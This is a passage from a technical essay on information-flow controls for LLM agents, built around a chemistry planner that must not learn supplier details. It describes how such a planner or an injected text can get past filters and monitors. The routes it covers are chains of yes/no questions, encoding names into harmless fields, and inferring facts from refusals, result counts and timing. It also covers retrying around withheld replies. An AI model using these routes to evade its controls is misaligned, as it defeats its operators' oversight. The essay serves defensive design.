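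The planner had instructions never to make assumptions about the values a tool call needs, and to stop if it had to see hidden data. Every travel task requires a model to read something hidden, yet with GPT-4o this planner completed 43% of them. Costa and colleagues attribute such successes to guesses, gaps in the benchmark's scoring and tasks where the right response is to do nothing, but they don't say how many successes each explains. In their tables, o1 completed only 2% of the travel tasks, and it may have followed the instruction to stop more strictly. However, their text describes o1's completion rates on such tasks as high.

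Variable names can also reveal data. When FIDES opens a record to check its fields one by one, it leaves the field names visible. In one travel run, a tool returned reviews in a record that used the hotel's name as the field name, so the placeholder contained the hotel's name. That was harmless because the user had already named the hotel. But a stock tool that listed nickel salts under their suppliers' names would show those names to the planner even if it labelled every value correctly. The tool could prevent this by labelling the whole record, because FIDES would then replace it with a single variable.

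### Impurities that point to a supplier

Database designers have long known a version of this called the inference problem. Suppose a company's database gives out total salaries but never an individual's. Someone asks for the total for a department of ten, and then for the nine members who joined before May. The difference is the tenth member's salary, even though both totals are permitted and correctly labeled. Noninterference doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what a system passes on, not what a reader can work out from it.

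The nickel paper could reveal its supplier in the same way. Suppose 40 firms sell nickel chloride, and the paper reports an unusual amount of cobalt in the salt that is found in only eight firms' products. The paper also mentions that the salt absorbed water during two days in transit and had to be dried. Only two of the eight firms could have delivered it in two days, and one more trace impurity might show which of them did. These details are all chemistry, and the planner needs them because the cobalt may explain the yield and the water changes the preparation.

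The numbers are invented, and real clues often overlap. If the eight firms all buy ore from the same region, a delivery time may rule out few of them. To learn anything about the supplier from the cobalt figure, the planner also needs to know the firms' products and delivery times, from its training or from a catalogue it has read.

So the right label for the cobalt figure is unclear. The domain rule labels a text with every subject it gives information about, and that depends on what information the planner already has. If the planner has the catalogue information, the figure gives it information about business as well as chemistry, and the program should hide the figure. Otherwise, the chemistry label is enough. An operator who assumes the planner has the catalogue information would have to hide most impurity data, since nearly every property of a purchased chemical gives some information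 about where it came from. An operator who labels the figure by its ordinary meaning lets the planner see the chemistry and accepts that it may infer the business information.

### Combinations of permitted text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that sit between a language model and its user and judge text by its meaning. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result about computation. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but the difficulty of detecting malware suggests that the practical problem is also hard.

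Their next result assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden when the model writes it in a code that the user can read. Any permitted output stands for a forbidden text in some code. A filter that receives only the output and can't tell which codes the user knows must therefore permit either all outputs or none.

This has little bearing on papers from a literature search, because their authors haven't agreed on a code with the planner. It matters more for the quarantined model, because the planner writes the questions and could specify how to answer them. But the program can read those questions too, and Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that examines both sides of an exchange.

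Even that filter can miss a combination. In a mosaic prompt, a user asks for harmless pieces of a forbidden text in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole text. This works only if the user knows how the pieces fit together. A model that supplies letters of the alphabet reveals nothing about the forbidden text, because a user who could arrange them into that text would already know it. The planner likewise needs the suppliers' catalogues to know how its pieces fit together.

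An operator could restrict an exchange to prepared questions and answers and check every combination beforehand. Glukhov and colleagues think this could be impractical. Even thirty separate facts form more than a billion combinations.

### Measuring a series of answers

If nobody can check every combination, an operator might at least estimate how much a series of answers reveals. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that compares what someone believed before and after the series. Let p be the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer beforehand, and q the probability afterwards. The leak is

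q log(q / p).

The logarithm measures how far the reader's belief moved, and the factor q gives more weight to a belief that ends up strong. Suppose the planner's confidence in the correct supplier rises from 10% to 90% in one case and from 0.1% to 0.9% in another. Confidence grows ninefold both times, so the base-2 logarithm is about 3.2 in each case. But the measure is 2.9 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, where the planner's final confidence is still below 1%.

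The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. The same filter checked all of a large model's inputs and outputs. A small attacking model asked the large model related questions that looked harmless, then used the replies to choose among the options. For comparison, another attack kept rewording its prompt to get the large model to answer the forbidden question directly.

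The related questions leaked 1.5 to 2.4 times as much as the rewording attack in four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A typical attack took about six exchanges, and attacks that used related questions set off the filter 0.03 to 0.34 times on average. The attacker began with a short list that contained the correct answer, so the experiment shows how well permitted answers help to narrow a list. Finding an answer without such a list would be harder.

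Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting the expected leak from the whole exchange. One way to enforce the limit is to return an empty reply at random, with a probability that depends on how much the real reply might reveal in the worst case. Honest users would receive empty replies too. The researchers prove that any defence that limits leaks in this way loses some usefulness.

To apply such a limit, an operator has to specify what the planner must not learn and estimate what it already believes. This might be feasible if the only secret is one supplier's identity. But the domain rule excludes every subject outside chemistry, so the operator would have to estimate the planner's beliefs about every fact in every other field.

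### Twenty questions

A yes-or-no answer seems easier to control, since it carries at most one bit. The limit for a series of answers comes from counting. After n answers, the planner has received one of at most 2ⁿ different sequences. If two organisations would lead to the same sequence, the planner can't tell them apart. To single out one of N organisations, it therefore needs

2ⁿ ≥ N, which means n ≥ log₂ N.

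For a million organisations, log₂ N is 19.9, so the planner needs 20 answers. Twenty are enough if each question halves the list, for instance by asking whether the name comes before a certain point in the alphabet. For the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, log₂ N is just under 33, so 33 answers can single out one person.

Other restricted answers carry more information. A choice among n categories carries at most log₂ n bits, a general limit that Garby and colleagues give when they let an agent copy a category from an untrusted email into the subject line of its reply. The table applies this limit to some fields the chemist's developer might allow, with temperatures in whole degrees, yields in whole percentages and a list of 20 metals.

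| Answer | Possible values | Bits, at most | Answers needed to single out one of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| A choice from eight options | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| A yield from 0 to 100% | 101 | 6.7 | 3 |
| A temperature from −100 to 500 °C | 601 | 9.2 | 3 |
| A metal, a temperature and a yield together | 1,214,020 | 20.2 | 1 |

A single record with three harmless fields can hold enough information to identify one organisation among a million, but the figures are upper limits. A quarantined model that fills in the fields honestly reports a metal, a temperature and a yield. The record would contain a name only if an injection in the paper or the planner's question led the model to encode one.

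Garby and colleagues object that an exception based on the size of an answer is hard to audit. Nobody can tell from a single run of FIDES whether a Boolean that passed was the harmless answer the developer intended or a real leak.

Twenty answers are enough only if the planner has a list of candidates. Without a list, it would need the text spelled out. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) described a worst case in which two permitted outputs are enough to spell out any text, because a computer stores text as a string of bits and a capable model can report them one by one. At eight bits per character, a 40-character address takes 320 answers.

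The planner needs fewer answers when it has background knowledge. If that knowledge narrows the candidates to the 40 firms that sell nickel chloride, six yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. If the planner already assigns a 90% probability to a particular firm, one answer is usually enough to confirm it.

The limit of one bit is also an average over the possible answers. Suppose the plant is equally likely to be in any of 100 towns, and the planner sends a query to check whether it is in Ghent. The answer is no 99 times in 100, which reveals very little, but a yes reveals the exact location, which is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information. On average, the query reveals only 0.08 bits. So a rule that permits one-bit answers can still reveal the whole location if the planner's guess is correct.

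An operator can cap the total number of bits by limiting the number of questions, but the harm depends on what those bits are about. A competitor can learn from one bit that the laboratory has run out of palladium, and that may be the only bit that matters. The planner, meanwhile, could receive thousands of bits about yields without breaking the domain rule.

### How many results, and which calls failed

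The planner also learns from information not usually treated as an answer, such as the number of results a tool returns. In one Slack run, a simpler system related to FIDES found the channel with the fewest messages by counting placeholders for messages it couldn't read. The chemist's planner could search for nickel catalysts along with a town's name. If the search returns one record for Ghent and none for Antwerp, the planner can guess where the plant is, even though the program hides the authors' affiliation.

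FIDES could hide the count if the search tool labelled the list of results as a whole. It would store the list as one variable, so the planner couldn't read the titles either. Alternatively, the program could always return the same number of placeholders and use the same message for an empty search, a refused call and a broken tool. That would make it harder for the planner to recover from ordinary errors.

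Refusals reveal something about content because they depend on labels, and labels depend on content. If the program refuses to open a variable because it contains geography, the planner learns that the passage mentions a place. LLMbda, the language that Garby and colleagues designed, reduces this leak. A program can check whether a value's label is within a given limit, but the check returns only yes or no, not the label. Under the domain rule, even that answer reveals whether a passage contains anything outside chemistry.

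Costa and colleagues deliberately do not track implicit flows. Their proof compares only runs with the same sequence of calls, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from the choice of calls. If the assistant searches for palladium substitutes only when stock is low, an observer who sees one such search learns that stock is low.

Full noninterference would close this gap, but the program would have to withhold the results of almost every search. The chemist's planner would need to have the same context whatever the hidden text contained. A search engine that indexes whole papers uses the affiliations too, so two versions of the nickel paper that differ only in the plant's location could appear at different places in the results, or one of them might not appear at all. An operator could keep the results from depending on the removed text by building the search index from text that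 the filter had already cleaned. But that requires filtering a whole library in advance, and it isn't possible with somebody else's search engine.

### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's strict mode is meant to cover the program's choices too, but Garby and colleagues found that two gaps remain.

The first involves a branch that the program skips. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, but its unchanged value shows that the branch was skipped, which reveals something about the secret. A monitor that only follows the current run can't label an assignment that never happens. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Denning's work on information flow took it up soon afterwards.

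LLMbda avoids the gap by stopping the program earlier. In one example, a program prompts a model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program sends a second message changing x to true. It then prompts the model for the value of x. LLMbda stops the program before it sends the second message, because that message depends on the secret and the conversation so far is public. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not be enough, because when the secret is false, the program never sends the second message, so the conversation would stay public and the answer about x would reveal the secret.

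Stopping a program also leaks information, because an observer can see that it didn't finish. Most information-flow systems, including LLMbda, accept this leak of about one bit per run.

CaMeL's second gap is that these bits can accumulate. Its interpreter tracks labels within a program, but the loop that requests a new program from the planner after a failure is ordinary Python outside the interpreter. Every attempt begins with clean labels, although the new program may depend on the error from the previous one. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't limit how much the attempts reveal together, so in principle they could reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the problem, but nobody has proved that this is enough. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, avoids the problem by rehearsing in a simulated bank, where errors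 can't depend on the customer's real data.

These examples show gaps in the tracking, but not that anyone has exploited them against a working agent. AgentDojo's fixed attacks don't test for these gaps.

A different problem with a program's choices did appear in the tests, when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The planner wrote a program that looped through the instructions, with a branch for each tool. The text in the file couldn't add a branch, but it could trigger any existing one, and two attacks succeeded this way. A plan written in advance offers little protection if it contains every possible action and the data determines which ones run.

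### What an observer can time

How much a program's choices reveal also depends on what an attacker can see. Dongol considers an attacker who receives some of the agent's messages and sees only their contents and order. A stronger attacker also sees when each step happens. An even stronger attacker also sees which requests the program refuses, through an error message or a log.

In his example of an exact approval, a user approves one particular reply to an email, and the program allows the agent to send that text once. The agent receives an injected instruction to send a private value instead. If the value differs from the approved reply, the program refuses the injected call and later sends the reply as planned. If the two are identical, the injected call goes out and uses up the approval, so the program refuses the planned one.

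The attacker receives a single message with the same text in both cases, so without timing it, they learn nothing from it that a well-behaved agent would have withheld. But the message arrives a step earlier if the private value matched the reply, so an attacker who can time it learns whether the two matched. An attacker who could see refusals would learn the same thing, since the refusal comes before the message in one case and after it in the other. The approval worked as intended, and the program sent only text that the user had approved.

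The chemist's planner is most like the attacker who sees refusals, because the program sends it a report when a call fails. In FIDES, the report includes the reason for the failure. A test that assumes the observer sees only successful messages would underestimate what the planner can learn.

### One attempt or many

These leaks matter more under the domain rule than under the injection rule, because a planner writes its own questions and can base each one on the previous reply. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page has to write it before the agent reads it, and may never find out why it failed. Attackers can plant many pages, but each page usually has to work by itself.

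An exception for Booleans would let a planner identify one organisation among a million by putting 20 yes-or-no questions to the quarantined model in a single task. The exception seemed reasonable in the calendar example because a stranger's email could influence the plan through only one Boolean.

Text that a filter should stop can also reach the planner through the filter's occasional mistakes. If the filter misses 2% of such text, a single planted passage has a 2% chance of getting through. Suppose the chemist wants to send the authors a sample, and the planner runs 50 searches that each find a different passage with the plant's address. If the filter's errors are independent, the planner has a 64% chance of reading the address at least once.

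A planner can get around the rule without trying to break it. Costa and colleagues instructed theirs to retry with a modified query whenever a tool returned nothing, which is sensible advice for a research assistant. Under a domain filter, the same instruction makes the planner look for a way around every withheld reply. Random refusals would only slow it down. If the program withheld half the replies at random, the planner would need two attempts on average, unless the program stored each question and recognised reworded versions of it.

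Proofs about prompt injection don't deal well with a planner that rephrases a failed search. Dongol's fence theorem, for example, excludes models that react to refusals or choose each tool call as they go, and such a planner does both.

The operator of a specialist system does have one advantage over a company that filters a chatbot, which is control over what the planner retains. A chatbot's user can save every answer and combine them later, where the company can't see it. A planner has only its context and any memory the program gives it. If the program starts each task with an empty context and no saved notes, the planner can't combine 20 answers from 20 different tasks. The chemist can still combine them, however, and might paste the result into the next request.

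## What would the strictest workable design look like?

No single control closes all of these leaks, but an operator can combine several. Armed forces and intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they bring outside data into networks that attackers must not reach. They use a series of separate steps, together called a cross-domain solution. The design below gives the catalyst chemist's assistant the same steps and adds controls for a planner that may itself search for what the program withholds.

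### Bringing data into a protected network

A cross-domain solution blocks everything by default. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2018), it lets information through only if all of the data conforms to a security policy, and its designers must make sure that nothing can bypass the checks. An import usually has three steps:

1. **One-way transfer.** A data diode is a piece of hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so a file can enter the network but nothing can leave by the same route. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's guide to the British rules, calls for separate import and export flows, with hardware fixing the direction of each.
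2. **Conversion.** Software turns a complex file, such as a PDF, into a much simpler type.
3. **Verification.** A checker tests the simple file against fixed rules and rejects it if it fails.

Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, another vendor's document, attributes this import pattern to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is now replacing it. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating cross-domain security as a single box that sits between two networks and removes all risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the new approach is a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and that new patterns will gradually replace the old ones.

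In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for cross-domain solutions. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the Raise the Bar strategy, which applies to all such solutions that protect classified government information. The office also publishes filtering standards and, according to a presentation by De Silva, runs a programme that tests the solutions.

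The order of the steps matters. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which covers industrial control systems, notes that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. If a diode brings in an untrusted file and software on the protected side opens it to make it safe, the file could exploit a bug in that software. The NCSC doesn't count this arrangement as cross-domain, and expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted content first.

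In the chemistry assistant, the quarantined model converts papers into fields. Text in a paper can manipulate the model, so the model belongs outside the boundary. A small program without a model should check the fields before they reach the planner's side.

### Format and meaning

A program can check a message's format with only the message and a rule. If the message gives a yield of 83%, the program can confirm that "yield" is a permitted field, that the value is a whole number from 0 to 100, that the unit is percent, and that nothing follows. The rule takes a few lines of code, and a developer can test it on all 101 permitted values. The NCSC calls this a "known good" model, which allows only data with the expected structure and values.

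Checking the meaning requires facts from outside the message. The 83 might be the yield, or it might be the share of the starting material that reacted, or part of a postcode that a manipulated model has encoded as a yield. All three would have the same format, so a checker would have to read and understand the paper to tell them apart. That would expose the checker to the same manipulation as the quarantined model.

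Glasswall mentions hardware that performs "semantic" verification as well as structural checks. Hardware can apply a rule such as "the parts of a mixture must add up to 100%" because this rule, too, compares only numbers in the message. It would not catch a false recipe whose parts add up correctly.

A simple check can be more useful if the format allows only safe values. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives the example of an AI system that sends settings to a factory. If it sends a drum orientation of "low" or "high" instead of 23.2 degrees, the factory only has to confirm that the word is one of those two, because both positions are safe.

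The NCSC also warns that a field may contain encoded data, which a checker should decode and examine. SMILES, a common notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, is a difficult case. A program can verify that the line describes a possible molecule, but somebody could still hide a message in the choice of atoms. The strict design therefore doesn't accept SMILES and instead identifies each catalyst by its number in a list that the chemist supplied.

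### Fields with units and ranges

Every tool in the strict design returns a record with the same few fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | One of 12 on the chemist's list | 3.6 |
| Yield | 0 to 100%, in whole percentages | 6.7 |
| Temperature | −100 to 500 °C, in steps of 10 | 5.9 |
| Solvent | One of 30, or "other" | 5.0 |
| How the authors measured the yield | By weighing, by instrument, or not stated | 1.6 |

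A record carries at most about 23 bits. A 1,500-character abstract takes up 12,000 bits as ordinary text, so a record's fields have far less room than an abstract for a supplier's name or a plant's location.

A range check can't catch a wrong unit. A temperature of 350 falls within the range whether the unit is degrees Celsius or kelvins, but 350 K is only 77 °C. The quarantined model therefore has to choose the unit from a list, and ordinary code converts the value. Rounding also loses information. If a reaction works at 78 °C and fails at 84 °C, the record gives 80 °C for both.

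Some details require interpreting the text, such as how the authors measured the yield. For these, the quarantined model selects an answer from a short list. If the planner could send any query, as in the agents that Jacob and colleagues built, a query could make the quarantined model output a yield of 1 if the plant is in Ghent. The strict design limits the planner to questions that the developer has written, so nobody can ask about anything the developer didn't foresee.

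### A plan written before the search

The planner reads the chemist's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a complete program. Ordinary code runs the program and returns one final record to the planner, in a format the program set in advance. The planner can't write a second program for the same task, so if a result mentions an unfamiliar company, it can't then decide to search for it.

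This design can require long programs and reduce performance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner had to write instructions for every situation it might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. The programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance under this design, although some small open models improved by up to 19%.

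The chemistry planner should lose less, because its tools return records in a known form and it doesn't have to plan for unexpected screens. But outside data can still determine which branch of its program runs. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent went to the attacker's website by following its own instructions for closing such notices. Similarly, a paper with an invented yield of 99% could make the chemist's program spend an hour simulating a useless catalyst.

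### The bit budget

The operator sets a limit, B, on how many bits the planner may read per task. Because the program fixes the form of the final record, the operator's software can check the limit before any tool runs. If the record has k values, and value i can take nᵢ different forms, the software accepts the program only if

log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ ≤ B.

The branches inside the program don't add to this total, because the planner receives only the final record. Checking in advance also prevents a program from leaking information by stopping halfway.

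The difficulty is choosing B. Twenty bits are enough to single out one organisation among a million, and most useful answers are longer than that. An order of merit for 12 catalysts can take 12! forms, or about 479 million, so it carries up to

log₂ 12! ≈ 28.8 bits.

Any budget that allows this ranking could also let through a name. The budget can stop the planner from collecting text in bulk, but only the fixed questions and fields make it unlikely that the 28.8 bits would contain a name.

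A limit per task also does little if the planner runs many tasks. A thousand rankings could carry up to 28,800 bits, or 3,600 characters of text. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) gives each destination of an agent's outgoing messages an allowance that refills over time. Metere concedes that an agent can still leak one bit by either sending a message or staying silent. An operator could set the same kind of allowance for what the planner reads in a day.

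### One error message and no memory

In the strict design, the planner receives "no value" for every kind of failure, whether nobody has tested a catalyst, a field fails its check, or the database is down. The final record contains no times and has the same number of rows whatever the search found. The program retries broken tools, so the planner doesn't need details of the failure.

The software writes the true reason to a log that only the operator can read. This reduces what leaks through refusals and result counts, but the planner can no longer tell the chemist whether a missing table entry reflects a gap in the literature or a network fault. A chemist who needs to know has to ask the operator. "No value" still reveals to the planner that something is missing, so the software should count it in the budget as a 102nd possible answer in the yield field.

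After each task, the program deletes the context, the variables and any notes, and starts the next task from the same saved state. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists session isolation among the NCSC's 13 older principles, along with audit and accounting. Clearing the memory keeps the planner from combining answers across tasks, but the assistant has to repeat earlier lookups and the chemist has to restate any preferences.

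### Exceptions with a name attached

Some useful text will never fit into the fields, so the design must allow exceptions. The program holds such text back until a reviewer has read it. The reviewer can approve, shorten or reject the text, and if it is rejected, the planner receives "no value". The log records the exact wording, the task, the reason and the reviewer's name. In Dongol's example, an injected message used up an approval, which shows why the reviewer should approve exact wording and not, say, everything from one paper.

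Government rules for importing data work in much the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires data that fails a security check to stay in quarantine until someone reviews it. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), requires a strictly limited list of people who may approve transfers of classified data. If a laboratory kept a similar list, the chemist waiting for an answer probably shouldn't be on it.

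A human reviewer can recognise a supplier's name in the middle of a method, which no format check can do. But reviewing the 8,000 passages in the earlier example would take 133 hours at one minute each. Approved text also uses far more bits than the fields do, about 800 for a sentence of 100 characters, so it needs a separate allowance.

### Ranking catalysts by measured yield

The chemist asks which of the 12 catalysts on the list gives the highest yield at about 80 °C. The planner writes a program that retrieves five papers for each catalyst and has the quarantined model fill in a record for each paper. The program then drops the records with the wrong temperature and sorts the catalysts by median yield. Catalysts without a yield go to the bottom, in the order of the chemist's list.

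The design handles this task well. One fixed program works whatever the papers contain, and all the necessary facts fit into the fields. The planner doesn't have to read the result, because the program can show the table directly to the chemist. If the chemist wants the planner to comment on the ranking, the planner needs the order, which is 28.8 bits. If it also needs the yields, the total would be about 80 bits, since the order can be worked out from the yields and adds nothing to the total.

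The ranking can still be wrong. Suppose the only paper on catalyst 4 reports a yield of 61% and explains that cobalt in the nickel salt had lowered it. The record contains the yield but not the explanation, so catalyst 4 ends up too far down the list. The planner can't detect this error, but a chemist who opened the paper would notice it.

### Explaining why two papers disagree

Suppose two papers report yields of 84% and 61% for the same catalyst, and the chemist asks why they differ. The program can compare the two records field by field. If the teams used different solvents, the program finds the difference, and the planner can suggest it as the cause.

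In this case, though, the fields match. The team with the higher yield had reused a magnetic stirring bar from an earlier experiment, and traces of palladium on the bar catalyzed part of the reaction. A footnote mentions the old bar, but neither paper links it to the yield. A model can find the explanation only if it reads both papers in full and connects the footnote with the fact that palladium clings to stirring bars. The developer could have the quarantined model choose a cause from a list, such as temperature, water, impurity or "other", but only someone who already suspected used stirring bars would list them. The quarantined model would probably choose "other", and the plan doesn't let the planner look again.

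Two changes could recover some of what the design has lost. First, a quarantined model could read both papers and write an explanation that the program shows to the chemist but not to the planner. The chemist might get the right answer, but the planner couldn't use it to propose the next experiment. This approach also fails if the domain rule covers the quarantined model. Second, a reviewer could release the footnote to the planner, but the reviewer would have to do most of the explaining first to know which footnote matters.

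### Choosing a reagent that the laboratory can buy

The chemist next asks for the best nickel salt the laboratory can get by Friday. The answer depends on who sells each salt, what they have in stock, where they are and how fast they deliver. These are facts about business and geography. Even a yes-or-no availability field, which would pass any format check, would break a rule that admits only chemistry.

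The operator can keep those facts out of the planner's context by splitting the task. The planner ranks the salts on chemical grounds, and an ordinary purchasing program then picks the highest-ranked one that a supplier can deliver in time. The program's choice never enters the planner's context. This works unless none of the listed salts is available. The planner would then have to receive that fact before it could suggest others, which the rule forbids.

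Price makes the split harder. If one salt gives an 84% yield at €400 a gram and another gives 80% at €9, few chemists would want the first. The ordering program could weigh yield against price with a formula, but the chemist has to write it before seeing what is for sale. Alternatively, the operator can add business and geography to the allowed subjects for this task, but the planner can then do the work the strict rule was meant to prevent.

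### A fixed collection instead of live tools

The strict design requires seven controls and a staff of reviewers, yet it handles only the ranking well. An operator could reasonably prefer to give up live searches. People would instead assemble a collection of papers, delete mentions of suppliers, places and employers, and give the planner the remaining text to read in full. Nobody outside could change a paper after the review, no query would leave the laboratory, and the operator could limit the search index to the edited text.

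The NCSC recommends a related arrangement for factories. Office systems that need a factory's operating data should query a copy of it in a separate zone and never connect to the factory's own systems. The data reaches that copy through a one-way transfer.

For the chemist, the fixed collection works better than the strict design. The planner can rank the catalysts without losing the remark about cobalt. If the collection contains both of the conflicting papers, the planner can also read the footnote about the stirring bar and work out why they conflict. No bit budget is needed, because reviewers have already approved everything in the collection. The fixed collection can't help with the purchase, but the strict design could do so only by leaving the choice to another program.

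Reviewing the papers takes a lot of work, but it doesn't have to be repeated for every question. At half an hour per paper, a collection of 2,000 papers takes 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of one person's time. If 40 relevant papers appear each month, reviewing them takes another 20 hours a month. The reviewers will miss some names, and the planner can still infer a supplier from an unusual set of impurities. But once the operator corrects a missed name, the correction applies to all later tasks, whereas a live search may return the name again from another page.

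The case for a live tool depends on what the tool returns. A simulator or laboratory instrument produces new numbers, which a fixed collection can't supply, and it adds little risk because the numbers have known units and no outsider writes them. A live literature search is justified if it is acceptable for a few stray facts to get through, and if either the chemist's questions range too widely for anyone to collect the papers in advance or a month's delay would make the answers useless. For every connection into an industrial system, the NCSC wants a written business case that states the benefit, the acceptable risk and the senior person responsible, and an operator could require the same for each live tool. Stock levels and prices change daily, so they need a live connection, but it can run to the ordering program instead of the planner.
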